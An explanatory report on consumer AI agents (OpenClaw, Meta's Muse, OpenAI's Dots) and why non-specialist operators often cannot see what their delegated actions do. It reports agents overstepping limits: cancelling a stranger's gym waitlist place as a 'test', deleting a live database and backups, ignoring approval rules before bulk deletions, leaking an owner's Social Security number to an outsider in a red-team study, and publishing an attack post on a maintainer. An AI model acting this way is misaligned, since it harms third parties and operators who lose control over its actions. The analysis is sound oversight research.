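# Easy-to-use AI agents and how non-specialists can see the consequences of what they delegate

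## What happens when a person delegates an action to an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or placing an order. Most current agents run on a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent with access to a booking site can reserve a table at a restaurant that a chatbot could only suggest. PBS explains that a person sets up an agent by giving a language model instructions and access to tools such as web search. The model then proposes a step, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next step. This cycle often repeats many times for a single request.

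In this report, an agent's operator is the person or organisation that gives it its task and access. (The AI industry has also used the word for a developer's business customers, and OpenAI has used it as a product name.) The provider is the company or project that builds and supplies the agent. An affected third party is anyone else the agent's action affects. Third parties are easy to forget because agents are usually advertised for small private errands. Booking things is the prime example in the marketing, as Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* points out, but many other people use the same booking systems.

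### The gym booking

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, wanted a spot in a pilates class that often filled up. He asked OpenClaw, an AI agent he ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and instructed through WhatsApp, to get him one. He had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report. Men's Fitness reports that Bird is also head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company, so what followed is not evidence that such accidents come from a lack of technical skill.

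OpenClaw is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built in November 2025. A user downloads it, connects it to an existing AI model and gives it simple instructions in a messaging app, "as if to a friend or colleague", as Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming* puts it. It has spread quickly. OpenClaw can have very wide access. In *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes one user's list of what it has: full command of the computer, a browser already logged in to the owner's accounts, the owner's files, email and calendar, and a memory that lasts from one session to the next. Zvi adds that OpenClaw is designed to act without asking.

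A few minutes after Bird's request, the agent reported that it could book him into classes well beyond the gym's normal window. Accounts differ on whether this meant weeks or months ahead, and on whether the agent had already made such bookings. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the first person's place on the list as a test, and that he was now third. Bird told it to undo this, but it could not. He then had it write to the gym's software supplier to disclose the flaw.

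The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) published the story on 10 August 2026, and news outlets that retold it disagree about the order of events. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the ABC reported that the cancellation happened before Bird asked to move up. Men's Fitness likewise writes that the agent "had already cancelled" the reservation. Bird's question comes before the cancellation in most other accounts, including Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* and the one in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

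Counting outlets does not help much, since nearly all of them rely on the same ABC report. In the passage that the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the ABC goes straight from Bird's question to the agent's answer that it "had kicked another gym-goer off the list as part of the testing". Bird learned of the events in that order, but they may have happened in a different one. The agent's message is in the past tense, so it fits both versions.

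The order of events affects how much Bird's words contributed. The security researcher Florian Roth, cited by The Next Web, objected to the picture of an agent running loose, arguing that Bird had asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. That objection has some merit if the question came first. If the cancellation came first, Bird had not yet mentioned the waiting list, and phrasing his second message better could not have prevented the cancellation. In either version, he did not ask the agent to remove anyone, and he found out afterwards.

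The only evidence for this episode is Bird's account and the messages that the ABC quoted. Bird has since deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview with the BBC. The software company, which could presumably check the story against its own records, told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Some commenters on Schneier's post disbelieved the story, one because it comes from someone with a financial interest in overselling AI. The story is therefore open to doubt, but the flaw is of an ordinary kind, and the exchange is detailed enough to trace an instruction from start to finish.

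### From instruction to report

A delegated action passes through six stages: instruction, interpretation, plan, tool calls, effects and report. Bird could see the whole instruction stage because he wrote the instructions. They were short, used everyday language, and didn't mention other members of the gym. People seldom state limits concerning others when they ask a colleague for a favour, because the colleague already knows those limits.

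In the interpretation stage, the model turns the words into a goal. A receptionist who is asked "can you move me to the top?" would treat it as a question about the gym's rules, and may say no. The agent appears to have treated the booking as a question about what the software would allow. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, calls the general pattern specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention (ASD, 2026). None of the published accounts describes the agent checking its understanding with Bird before it acted.

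A better instruction might have prevented this, but Engadget doubts that anyone would think to request a gym class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". Graham Barlow of TechRadar, quoted by The Next Web, now ends every prompt with a general rule that the agent may use only the options open to an ordinary user and must ask before doing anything irreversible. His rule covers the gym case well, but it requires the operator to foresee, at the first stage, a kind of trouble that appears only at the third.

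In that third stage, the agent plans which steps to take. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent told Bird that it wanted to find out whether the booking software checked who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling one. The test would have been harmless on a practice copy of the system, but on the live system it cancelled a real reservation. The planning stage was also the last point at which the agent could have asked Bird before anyone was affected. He could have refused, but he did not know what the agent was planning.

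A tool call is a single request that the agent sends to another program. Here the requests went to the booking system's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it commands. `createReservation` makes a booking, `joinWaitlist` adds a person to a queue, and `cancelReservation` cancels a booking. When the agent tried the first two on another member's behalf, the system returned "403 Forbidden", a standard web response to a request that the sender isn't allowed to make. According to the agent's account in The Next Web, `cancelReservation` had no such check.

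The gym's website displayed limits that the underlying system did not enforce, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. A member using the website would probably never have encountered this gap, because people usually stop when they see a greyed-out date or a missing button. The agent used the API directly, where only the API's own checks could stop it. Bird was on WhatsApp, so he saw none of this until the agent described it to him in its own words.

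The member who was first on the waiting list lost that place. Bird moved from fourth to third, and the two people between them each moved up as well. IBTimes UK reports that Bird took first place himself, but the agent's message contradicts this. If Bird had looked at the waiting list instead of his messages, he would presumably have seen his number fall by one, as if the other member had changed plans. The agent could identify that member to him only by a user code of 32 letters and digits, so Bird had no name and no way to apologise. The Next Web found no sign that anyone ever told the member what had happened.

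The agent's last step is to report back, and in this case its report was fairly candid. The agent stated what it had done, gave a reason, and told Bird when he asked that it could not restore the person. It also apologised, writing "I should have been more careful" in the message that Tom's Hardware quotes. But Bird's only source was the agent's own report, which was full of technical terms like "authorisations checks" and the 403 code. A head of AI like Bird can recognise a security flaw from those terms and think of warning the supplier, but an operator without his background might have taken in only the good news about third place.

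The agent handled one action in the story differently. When Bird asked it to email the software company, it showed him a draft and sent the email after he replied, "Yeah, send it." He could read the considerate message in full beforehand, but he learned of the cancellation only after it had happened. Nothing about the two actions explains this difference. If anything, the email was the safer of the two, since its recipient could ignore it.

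Those two actions differ in the visibility of their consequences, meaning how far an operator can learn what an action will do or has done, whom it affects, and whether it can be reversed, in time to act on that knowledge. By the end of the exchange, Bird had a good idea of what the action had done and whether it could be reversed, but knew who was affected only by a code. All of this came too late to act on, and an account that arrives too late gives an operator no visibility, however accurate or detailed it is.

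### Who bears the consequences, when they appear, and whether anyone can reverse them

AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Bird as the deployer, its word for the operator, and both Anthropic and Steinberger as developers in the gym case. The provider's role was divided because OpenClaw is not an Anthropic product and Anthropic's model does not book gym classes by itself. Australian law has not settled which of these parties, if any, would be liable. The entry lists both the removed member and gym members in general as affected. Including gym members in general seems right, because any class that Bird could book before the window opened had one place fewer for people who waited their turn.

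In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave his OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

The other incident, on 25 April, hit PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to run their bookings. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports founder Jer Crane's account that an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, found an access credential in an unrelated file and deleted the company's live database along with its backups. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The crisis lasted 30 hours, and the rental businesses had to reconstruct months of booking records by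 hand, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

The table sorts the consequences of all three cases. The entries on timing and reversal are partly inference from the reported facts.

| Consequence | Who bears it | When it appears | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings beyond the gym's window | Other members who want those classes | When the normal window opens, weeks or months later | Yes, if Bird gives up the bookings before the class |
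| Loss of first place on the waiting list | The removed member | When the member next checks the list | Not the agent; the member can rejoin at the back |
| More than 500 messages | Boyd, his wife and his contacts | At once | No; an apology can follow |
| Deletion of the PocketOS database and backups | PocketOS and the rental businesses it serves | Almost at once | In part, through manual work by the customers |

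Whether an action can be reversed depends on who tries to reverse it. Bird's agent could remove a stranger from the list but could not put the stranger back, because the software restricted the second command but not the first. The gym's staff could presumably have restored the place if someone had told them before the class, but afterwards it would have been useless. Reversing an action also takes work, and some of it may fall to people other than the operator who caused the damage. At PocketOS, customers did part of this work, which took them hours of retyping.

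The size of a loss doesn't reliably predict whether the operator will notice it. The damage at PocketOS was by far the greatest of the three cases, and Crane could hardly have missed it because his own company had stopped working. Boyd's agent was pestering him along with other people. Bird lost nothing and even gained a place, so he would have had no reason to ask how if the agent's message had said only that he was now third.

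## Which skills the interface removes, and who then becomes an operator

Andrew Bird could have automated his gym bookings without an AI agent by writing a script, a short program that sends a fixed series of commands to another program. He would have had to find out which commands the gym's booking system accepts, obtain an access key (a long password that one program presents to another), write the code and schedule a computer to run it at the right hour. That much work would put most people off, but whoever does it learns what the program will do. To remove a stranger from a class with a script, Bird would have had to type `cancelReservation` himself and supply the stranger's user code.

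OpenClaw spared him the choice of commands. The products that followed it have removed most of the work that was left.

### From code to a text thread

OpenClaw's operator still has to do some technical work, installing it on a computer and linking it to other services. One of the project's maintainers, who goes by Shadow, warned on Discord that OpenClaw was not safe for people who could not use a command line, the window in which programmers type instructions to a computer.

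Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026. The headline of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it the first personal AI agent "Built for Everyone". Operators write to it in an interface that Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* compares to a text thread. Muse works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, so operators have nothing to install except an app. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) says they can also reach it through the web or WhatsApp, without the app. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. Heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month.

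Muse launched in the United States and then in Canada. Mynavi News' *Meta「Muse」に音声対話と動くアバター 会話中もバックグラウンドで作業* (2026) reports that it reached Japan, its first market outside North America, on 23 October. dpa-AFX's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026) reports that it launched in the United Kingdom in November for people aged 18 and over.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its own agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express. Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you* explains that the operator creates the dot on a computer, names it, chooses apps from a menu and reviews the access each one gets. None of this takes technical skill. The main obstacle for consumers was price, because Dots required a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI also limited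 Dots to adults and excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

OpenAI soon lifted those limits. On 2 December it opened Dots to its $20 Plus plan, Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots was also available in the European countries previously left out. Subscribers pay no additional fee, according to Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills*, and OpenAI has given no date for free accounts. The company had cut the price of an agent before. Operator, its web-browsing agent of early 2025, required a $200 plan, but its successor that July was included in the $20 plan, according to BGR's *Demand for ChatGPT Agent is so high* (2025).

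| | Script | OpenClaw | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The operator writes the program and finds a computer to run it | The operator installs it on a computer | An app, a website or WhatsApp | The ChatGPT desktop app or website |
| Accounts and keys | A login or access key for each service | A link to a language model, a messaging app and each service | The operator connects services inside Muse | A paid ChatGPT account; the operator picks apps from a menu |
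| Cost | Mostly the operator's time | Free software; the language model usually costs extra | Free, or $20 or $100 a month | From $100 a month at launch; $20 since 2 December 2026 |
| Form of instruction | Code that names every command | Chat messages in everyday language | Chat messages; also live speech in the US since November 2026 | Chat messages or calls; also texts for some subscribers |
| Who could use it | People who can program | People who can install it, or know someone who can | The US public, then Canada, Japan and the UK | Adults on Pro and some business plans, then Plus subscribers |

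A programmer can use any of the four. Most of the other people in the table's last row are non-specialist operators, meaning they lack the training to inspect or predict the technical steps an agent takes to carry out a task. They could hardly become operators with a script, but they need only a phone to become operators with Muse.

### Who has taken them up

OpenClaw claimed more than three million users worldwide in April 2026, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. The report does not explain how the project counted them, and outsiders can't easily count the users of free software that people run on their own machines. The figure may well include people who installed it once and gave up.

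The figures for Muse are better, and they vary with what is counted. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, according to The Indian Express, and 10.9 million by late October, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people had set Muse up. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports his estimate that around 25% use it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that more than four million people use Muse in some way, of whom more than three million give it at least one prompt a week.

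The internal data may come from an earlier week than Zuckerberg's figures, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Still, a fairer guess at Muse's regular users in its first weeks is between a quarter and a half of the headline number. Even a prompt doesn't prove that someone delegated an action, since it may be a question that Muse answers in text. The difference between the three million and the four million means that up to about a million people a week used Muse without asking it for anything. Some may only have read its suggestions, but Muse also continues with old tasks after its operator closes the app, so a person can be an active operator in a week when they give no instructions.

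Many of these people are spending money, and Zuckerberg named shopping as the most common use. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports an average of $200 per purchase, while Asianet Newsable reports him saying only that more than a quarter of users average over $200. Under the second version, most users could be buying little or nothing.

The large number cited for Dots is a count of potential users. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers. That probably includes people on the cheaper Go plan, which does not come with Dots, and most of the rest may never create one.

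Before these launches, the typical operator was probably an office professional in a rich country. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 study of Comet, a web browser from the search company Perplexity with a built-in agent. The study found that use was mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. The paper also reports that agent and chatbot use rises with a country's income per person, but cautions that this research mainly covers American platforms and that evidence on Chinese ones is limited.

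That is a serious gap, because OpenClaw drew enthusiasm in China in early 2026. Tencent and Z.ai, two Chinese technology companies, announced services based on it, and other developers adapted it to Chinese language models and messaging apps. In March the central government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks over security concerns, while several local governments announced measures to build an industry around it. These reactions are signs of wide interest, but nobody can work out the number of operators from them.

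Small firms are also hard to identify in the figures. Some small businesses and freelancers use OpenClaw to look for customers, but the Muse totals do not separate business orders from household shopping.

### What the new operators gain

Providers advertise agents for dull errands that many people never get round to, and lose money as a result. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that Meta's examples include chasing refunds, renewing car insurance and looking for a cheaper energy deal. OpenAI describes a dot that detects that a recently bought television now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the operator approves. For someone starting a business, a dot is supposed to help build a website, make a launch video and keep looking for customers. Large companies have employees for all of this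 work, which a sole trader usually does in the evening or leaves undone.

These are advertising claims, not measured benefits, but the gain is real. A firm without technical staff could never have written the scripts, so it is often fair to compare its agent with no automation at all. Requiring such a firm to learn programming first would usually leave it without automation.

Disabled people may gain even more. When Meta added live voice conversation to Muse on 5 November 2026, initially in the US, Mynavi News gave walking and cooking as situations in which a keyboard or screen is awkward to use. For someone with a severe tremor or very poor sight, using a keyboard or screen is always awkward. An agent that fills in a badly designed web form on spoken instructions could let that person do the task without a helper, but they may not be able to check the result. Axios notes that users can see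 the browser Muse works in, but this is little help to an operator who cannot see the screen.

### What people used to learn along the way

Writing scripts teaches habits that protect the programmer and other people. Many programmers learn to keep backups after a mistyped command deletes something they wanted. Careful programmers also test a script first, by having it list the files it would delete or by trying it on a practice copy of the system. A third habit is limiting access rights. Many services let the person who creates an access key decide what it can do, such as read records but not delete them, so the programmer at least sees that there is a choice.

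Bird's agent had no practice copy to test on. At PocketOS, a narrower access credential might have saved the database, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have spared customers most of their retyping.

Skill allows operators to take these precautions, but they may still neglect them. Plenty of people have copied scripts from the internet without reading them, and PocketOS was itself a software company. A non-specialist may not even know that the precautions exist.

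Providers of the newer products now do some of the protective work themselves. Muse and Dots run on cloud computers, so a botched command does not affect the family photographs on an operator's laptop unless the operator has connected them. According to TechRepublic, Muse can make purchases with a single-use card number, a precaution few amateur script writers would have taken. OpenAI is also testing a way for subscribers to run other companies' apps on their ChatGPT allowance without creating an access key. This removes a technical step but still lets subscribers set a limit for each app.

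A provider cannot know the details of an operator's own affairs, such as which email is the only copy of an agreement or which cousin must not hear about the party. The operator knows these details but has had no reason to learn that a computer program might need them. Most people also have no practice copy of their inbox, so the first time they let an agent tidy it, they are working on the real one.

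Results are also harder to check outside programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, describes software development, Codex's original purpose, as a field where AI's outputs are comparatively easy to verify. A programmer can run new code to see whether it works, but a message to a landlord can't be tested this way because its effect depends on how the landlord takes it.

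### Should an agent be hard to install?

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, has defended leaving some of the difficulty in place. "I purposefully didn't make it simpler so people would stop and read and understand," he told AFP in March 2026. He wanted users to learn that AI makes mistakes and to understand prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. Wendi Whitmore of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks answered in the same report that expecting users to build their own safeguards is "pretty unrealistic". She argued that people try a new technology first and ask how to secure their data later.

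OpenClaw's history mostly supports Whitmore, though her employer sells security, so she has an interest in the answer. A difficult installation filters for people who can install software, but they can complete every step without reading about prompt injection. Bird, Chris Boyd and Summer Yue of Meta all work in technology and were well equipped to understand the warnings. Yue posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios.

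These cases do not prove that the obstacle was useless. If only technical people could install OpenClaw, they would have most of the accidents, and nobody can count the accidents that beginners avoided by giving up. The obstacle may have prevented a good deal of harm by limiting the number of operators. That benefit is different from the understanding Steinberger hoped for, and the same obstacle also kept out people who would have used the agent well.

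Difficult installation was unlikely to keep beginners out for long. One capable friend can install OpenClaw for a whole family, and a company can do it for thousands of customers. OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026 with faster installation and a redesigned interface, but its isolated space for running untrusted code was still off by default. Muse arrived nine days later. Once a free agent is available in WhatsApp, a difficult installation elsewhere mainly affects which product a beginner chooses.

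### What beginners could not do

Easy set-up does not make an agent easy to supervise. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time, though most of them often used chatbots. In hour-long video sessions, each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They used one of two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator or Manus, and said aloud what they thought was happening.

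The sessions went well by the usual measures. Participants generally completed the tasks, though the researchers had picked simple ones. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task and the agent. One participant (P26) was delighted with slides that would otherwise have taken weeks.

Participants had trouble from the first instruction. Some expected to work step by step and typed only the first step, which the agent treated as the entire task. Others put everything they could think of into the first message because they feared the agent would otherwise make mistakes. Neither group could tell in advance how much the agent needed to know. Another participant, P16, described the problem as mutual, since the agent does not ask for obvious information that the person has not thought to mention.

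Participants also misread the controls. When Google Slides required a sign-in, Operator prompted the user to press "Take Over", sign in and then hand control back. Some thought they had to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one complained. Several participants wanted a way to pause or stop the agent, including P26, who had been so pleased with the slides. When a result was poor, some preferred to start again rather than ask for corrections, because they did not trust the agent to make a small change.

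Participants also could not easily follow the work. Manus produced a detailed log, but users had trouble finding the important steps in it. Agents sometimes built slides with programming tools that participants had not expected and did not know how to oversee. One participant with more technical knowledge asked why the agent was clicking through web pages when it could have requested the information directly from other programs, a question that only someone who knew about the alternative could ask.

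The most worrying result is that many users did not notice when Operator failed. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot, and Operator generally froze without an error message. "I didn't realize it was failing," said P30. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves.

Shome and colleagues' study had no comparison group, 23 of its 31 participants were men, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into a newer product. People may also learn with practice what they missed in an hour. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the tasks were easy and participants watched the agent work while an interviewer kept asking them what they thought it was doing. Even so, some mistook a frozen screen for progress.

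## How consequences drop out of the operator's view

The beginners in Shome and colleagues' study were watching the screen while the agent worked, but operators outside a laboratory are often doing something else. What they fail to learn also depends on whether the information is lost in the instruction, during the work, or in a finished product that seems to work properly.

### Limits that nobody stated

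An operator who asks an agent to order milk tea thinks the request is complete. On the shop's website, they would have had to choose a size and a number of cups. The agent makes those choices when it fills in the form for them, and they may not find out what it chose until the drinks arrive.

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The researchers screened 1,850 Reddit posts, kept the 221 that described unintended consequences, and then interviewed 14 users. One of them, a machine learning engineer, asked how anyone ordering milk tea could know all the available options or what the shop calls them. Users described agents that ordered too much when the instruction gave no quantity. Agents also typed "example" into an address field when the user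 had not supplied an address.

An incomplete instruction can also lead an agent to buy something when the user only wanted information. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Nothing showed him that the agent had read his request differently from how he meant it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and sorts 695 incidents from two public catalogues of AI failures into 12 overlapping types. The most common type, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. About two thirds of those incidents involved chatbots and similar tools whose user took part at every turn, so close involvement does not reliably expose a misunderstanding.

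### Permitted steps, unwanted outcome

Most agents' controls apply to single operations, such as running a command or opening a mailbox. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that this is the wrong level. People ask for a task in everyday language, the software allows or forbids operations, and the harm arises in the outcome, the combined result of all the operations. A record could show that a user approved 47 operations without showing the outcome.

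In an experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents, which had their own email accounts and ran on isolated virtual machines. One agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, in which the team had planted a Social Security number and bank details. Jarvis refused an outsider's direct request for the Social Security number. But when the outsider asked for a list of recent emails and then for their text, Jarvis supplied both, including the number and the bank details. Listing and quoting emails are ordinary tasks for a mailbox assistant, so an owner who checked its permissions would have found nothing odd.

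A slower example in Wang and colleagues' collection fits Huang's argument even better. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business talked the Claude agent running it into lowering prices, giving away stock and buying things such as a live fish, until the business went broke. The agent needed to be able to set prices and order goods to do its job, and no single discount would have seemed likely to ruin the business.

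Huang's own three examples fit less well:

- An investor was building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes the code, and had set firm limits in capital letters. The agent deleted 1,206 records of company executives anyway.
- Amazon's coding agent deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Wang and colleagues add that it had inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes.
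- Summer Yue of Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. (Axios wrote of files on her Mac.)

In all three cases, the harmful operation was a deletion that someone had forbidden or made subject to approval. A block that the agent could not bypass would have prevented the damage without anyone having to predict the outcome of a long sequence of operations. The same is true of the deletion at PocketOS. Even in Jarvis's case, a rule on single operations might have stopped the leak, if it had barred Jarvis from sending the owner's emails to strangers.

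Huang's distinction between operation and outcome holds up better when applied to what an operator can understand from a single step. A user of Google's coding agent Antigravity wanted to clear one project's cache of temporary files. The agent ran a command that deleted a whole section of the hard drive and bypassed the recycle bin. A programmer reading the command beforehand might have noticed that it pointed at the wrong place. A non-specialist would have seen a line of code beside a request they really had made, and would not have known what the code would do, even though it was a single operation.

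Huang favours having users approve a desired end state before work starts, and cites a Google DeepMind proposal to delegate only tasks whose outcome software can verify. Many errands, such as the message to a landlord, would fail that test. A description of the end state can also leave things out, like any other instruction. "A place in the pilates class" is easy to verify, but an agent could get one by removing a stranger. Outcome checks would be a useful addition for slow losses like the vending business's, but they come too late to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

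### Work in the background

OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, a routine its developers call a heartbeat. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a short all-clear message that the software hides from the owner. This spares the owner up to 48 pointless messages a day, but an owner who hears nothing can't tell whether the agent found nothing to do, the agent did something without mentioning it, or the check never ran. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, scheduled tasks often did fail to start. The agents also rarely used these routines to pursue goals on their own, and usually asked for instructions instead.

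An agent with an email account can also work for other people while its owner is away. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. It asked for approval before this drastic step, as a careful agent should, but it asked the researcher, who had no authority over the account. She confirmed, and Ash lost access to its mail. Its owner had to reinstall the software by hand, and the secret email was still in the mailbox on the email company's website.

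In other background failures, the operator sees only a result or a bill. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another case, an attacker placed instructions in the queue of a cryptocurrency-trading agent. Nobody saw the queued instructions, and about $106,200 left the account.

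Agents also waste time and money. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find those that described a failure in delegated work. The model identified 4,367 such posts, containing 6,623 separate failures in 23 categories. In the largest category, with 15.4% of the failures, the agent kept running or using up resources without making progress. One Cursor user wrote that the agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. An operator who sees only that the agent is "working" can't tell whether it is stuck or making progress on a difficult task.

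### Errors carried from step to step

A user in Zhang and colleagues' study asked an agent to look up flights for the 19th and the 26th, but it selected the 18th and the 27th. If an agent then compared fares for those dates and recommended the cheapest, the recommendation could be useless even if every later step was correct. The later steps would use the wrong dates with no sign of the error, and the fares would look like fares for the right trip.

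Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, and errors were independent and never corrected, it would complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and their errors are often related, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate.

Checking the beginning of the work may not reveal later errors. An interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that an agent could find the right page of a university department and then get all the information after that wrong. An operator who watched only the first minute would have had good reason to be reassured. Another user reported an agent that announced a click at one position but clicked at another, with both coordinates exactly doubled. Anyone reading along would have seen nothing wrong with the stated position.

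People can carry errors forward as well. Wang and colleagues count 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people, and in 114 of them a person was involved at every turn. One involved a A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. Deloitte has far more people to check a document than a sole trader does, but the invented references resembled real ones, and apparently nobody had looked them up.

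### People outside the conversation

An operator can eventually learn about many of these failures because their own files or money are missing. When the loss falls on someone else, that person may notice it but usually doesn't know that an agent was involved. The member who lost a place on the gym's waiting list could have complained to the gym, but had no way of knowing about Andrew Bird.

People who send emails are in a similar position. Ash gave an outsider a file listing 124 emails, with senders' addresses and subject lines, and then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the outsider. People who write to an acquaintance do not expect that acquaintance's software to pass their emails on, and they could not tell from their own mailboxes that it had.

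Some effects are public, but the person affected still has no part in the exchange that produced them. A volunteer who maintained a software project rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. The Amazon outage cut off people in mainland China who had never used the coding agent. Wang and colleagues write that in the incidents where an agent took the lead, the person harmed often had no interface to it. They do not give a count, and their sources would miss most of the small cases, such as a lost place in a queue, because these seldom make the news. The gym story did only because the operator told it himself.

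### Missing safeguards and the Moltbook exposure

A website that restricts access to its database looks the same to its owner as one that does not. On both, pages load, customers sign in and new messages appear. The difference shows only when someone tries to open records they should not be able to see, and an owner has little reason to try.

Moltbook, launched on 28 January 2026, is a discussion site meant for AI agents to write on and people to read. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He described what he wanted and AI produced the software, a practice known as vibe coding. In this report's terms, he was the operator of the AI that built the site, and the people who signed up were affected third parties.

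*Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Supabase, the service that stored Moltbook's data, allows such keys to be public because a separate set of rules, called row-level security, decides who may read or change each record. Moltbook's database lacked these rules, so anyone with the key had the powers of an administrator. Fortune (2026) pointed out that visitors did not need to log in.

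The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account. It also held some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. A few of the conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so one missing setting at Moltbook put accounts at another company at risk. Strangers could also rewrite posts, and Wiz changed one to prove it. Thousands of agents read the site, so an attacker could have used a rewritten post for prompt injection.

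Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook's team made its first repair at 23:29. A second repair at 00:13 covered the private messages, but the researchers found that they could still edit posts. After a third repair, they found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses of people waiting for a new product. The team made the fourth and last repair at 01:00. Security professionals who knew what they were looking for needed several rounds to find everything, so an ordinary site owner could hardly have found it all by looking at the pages.

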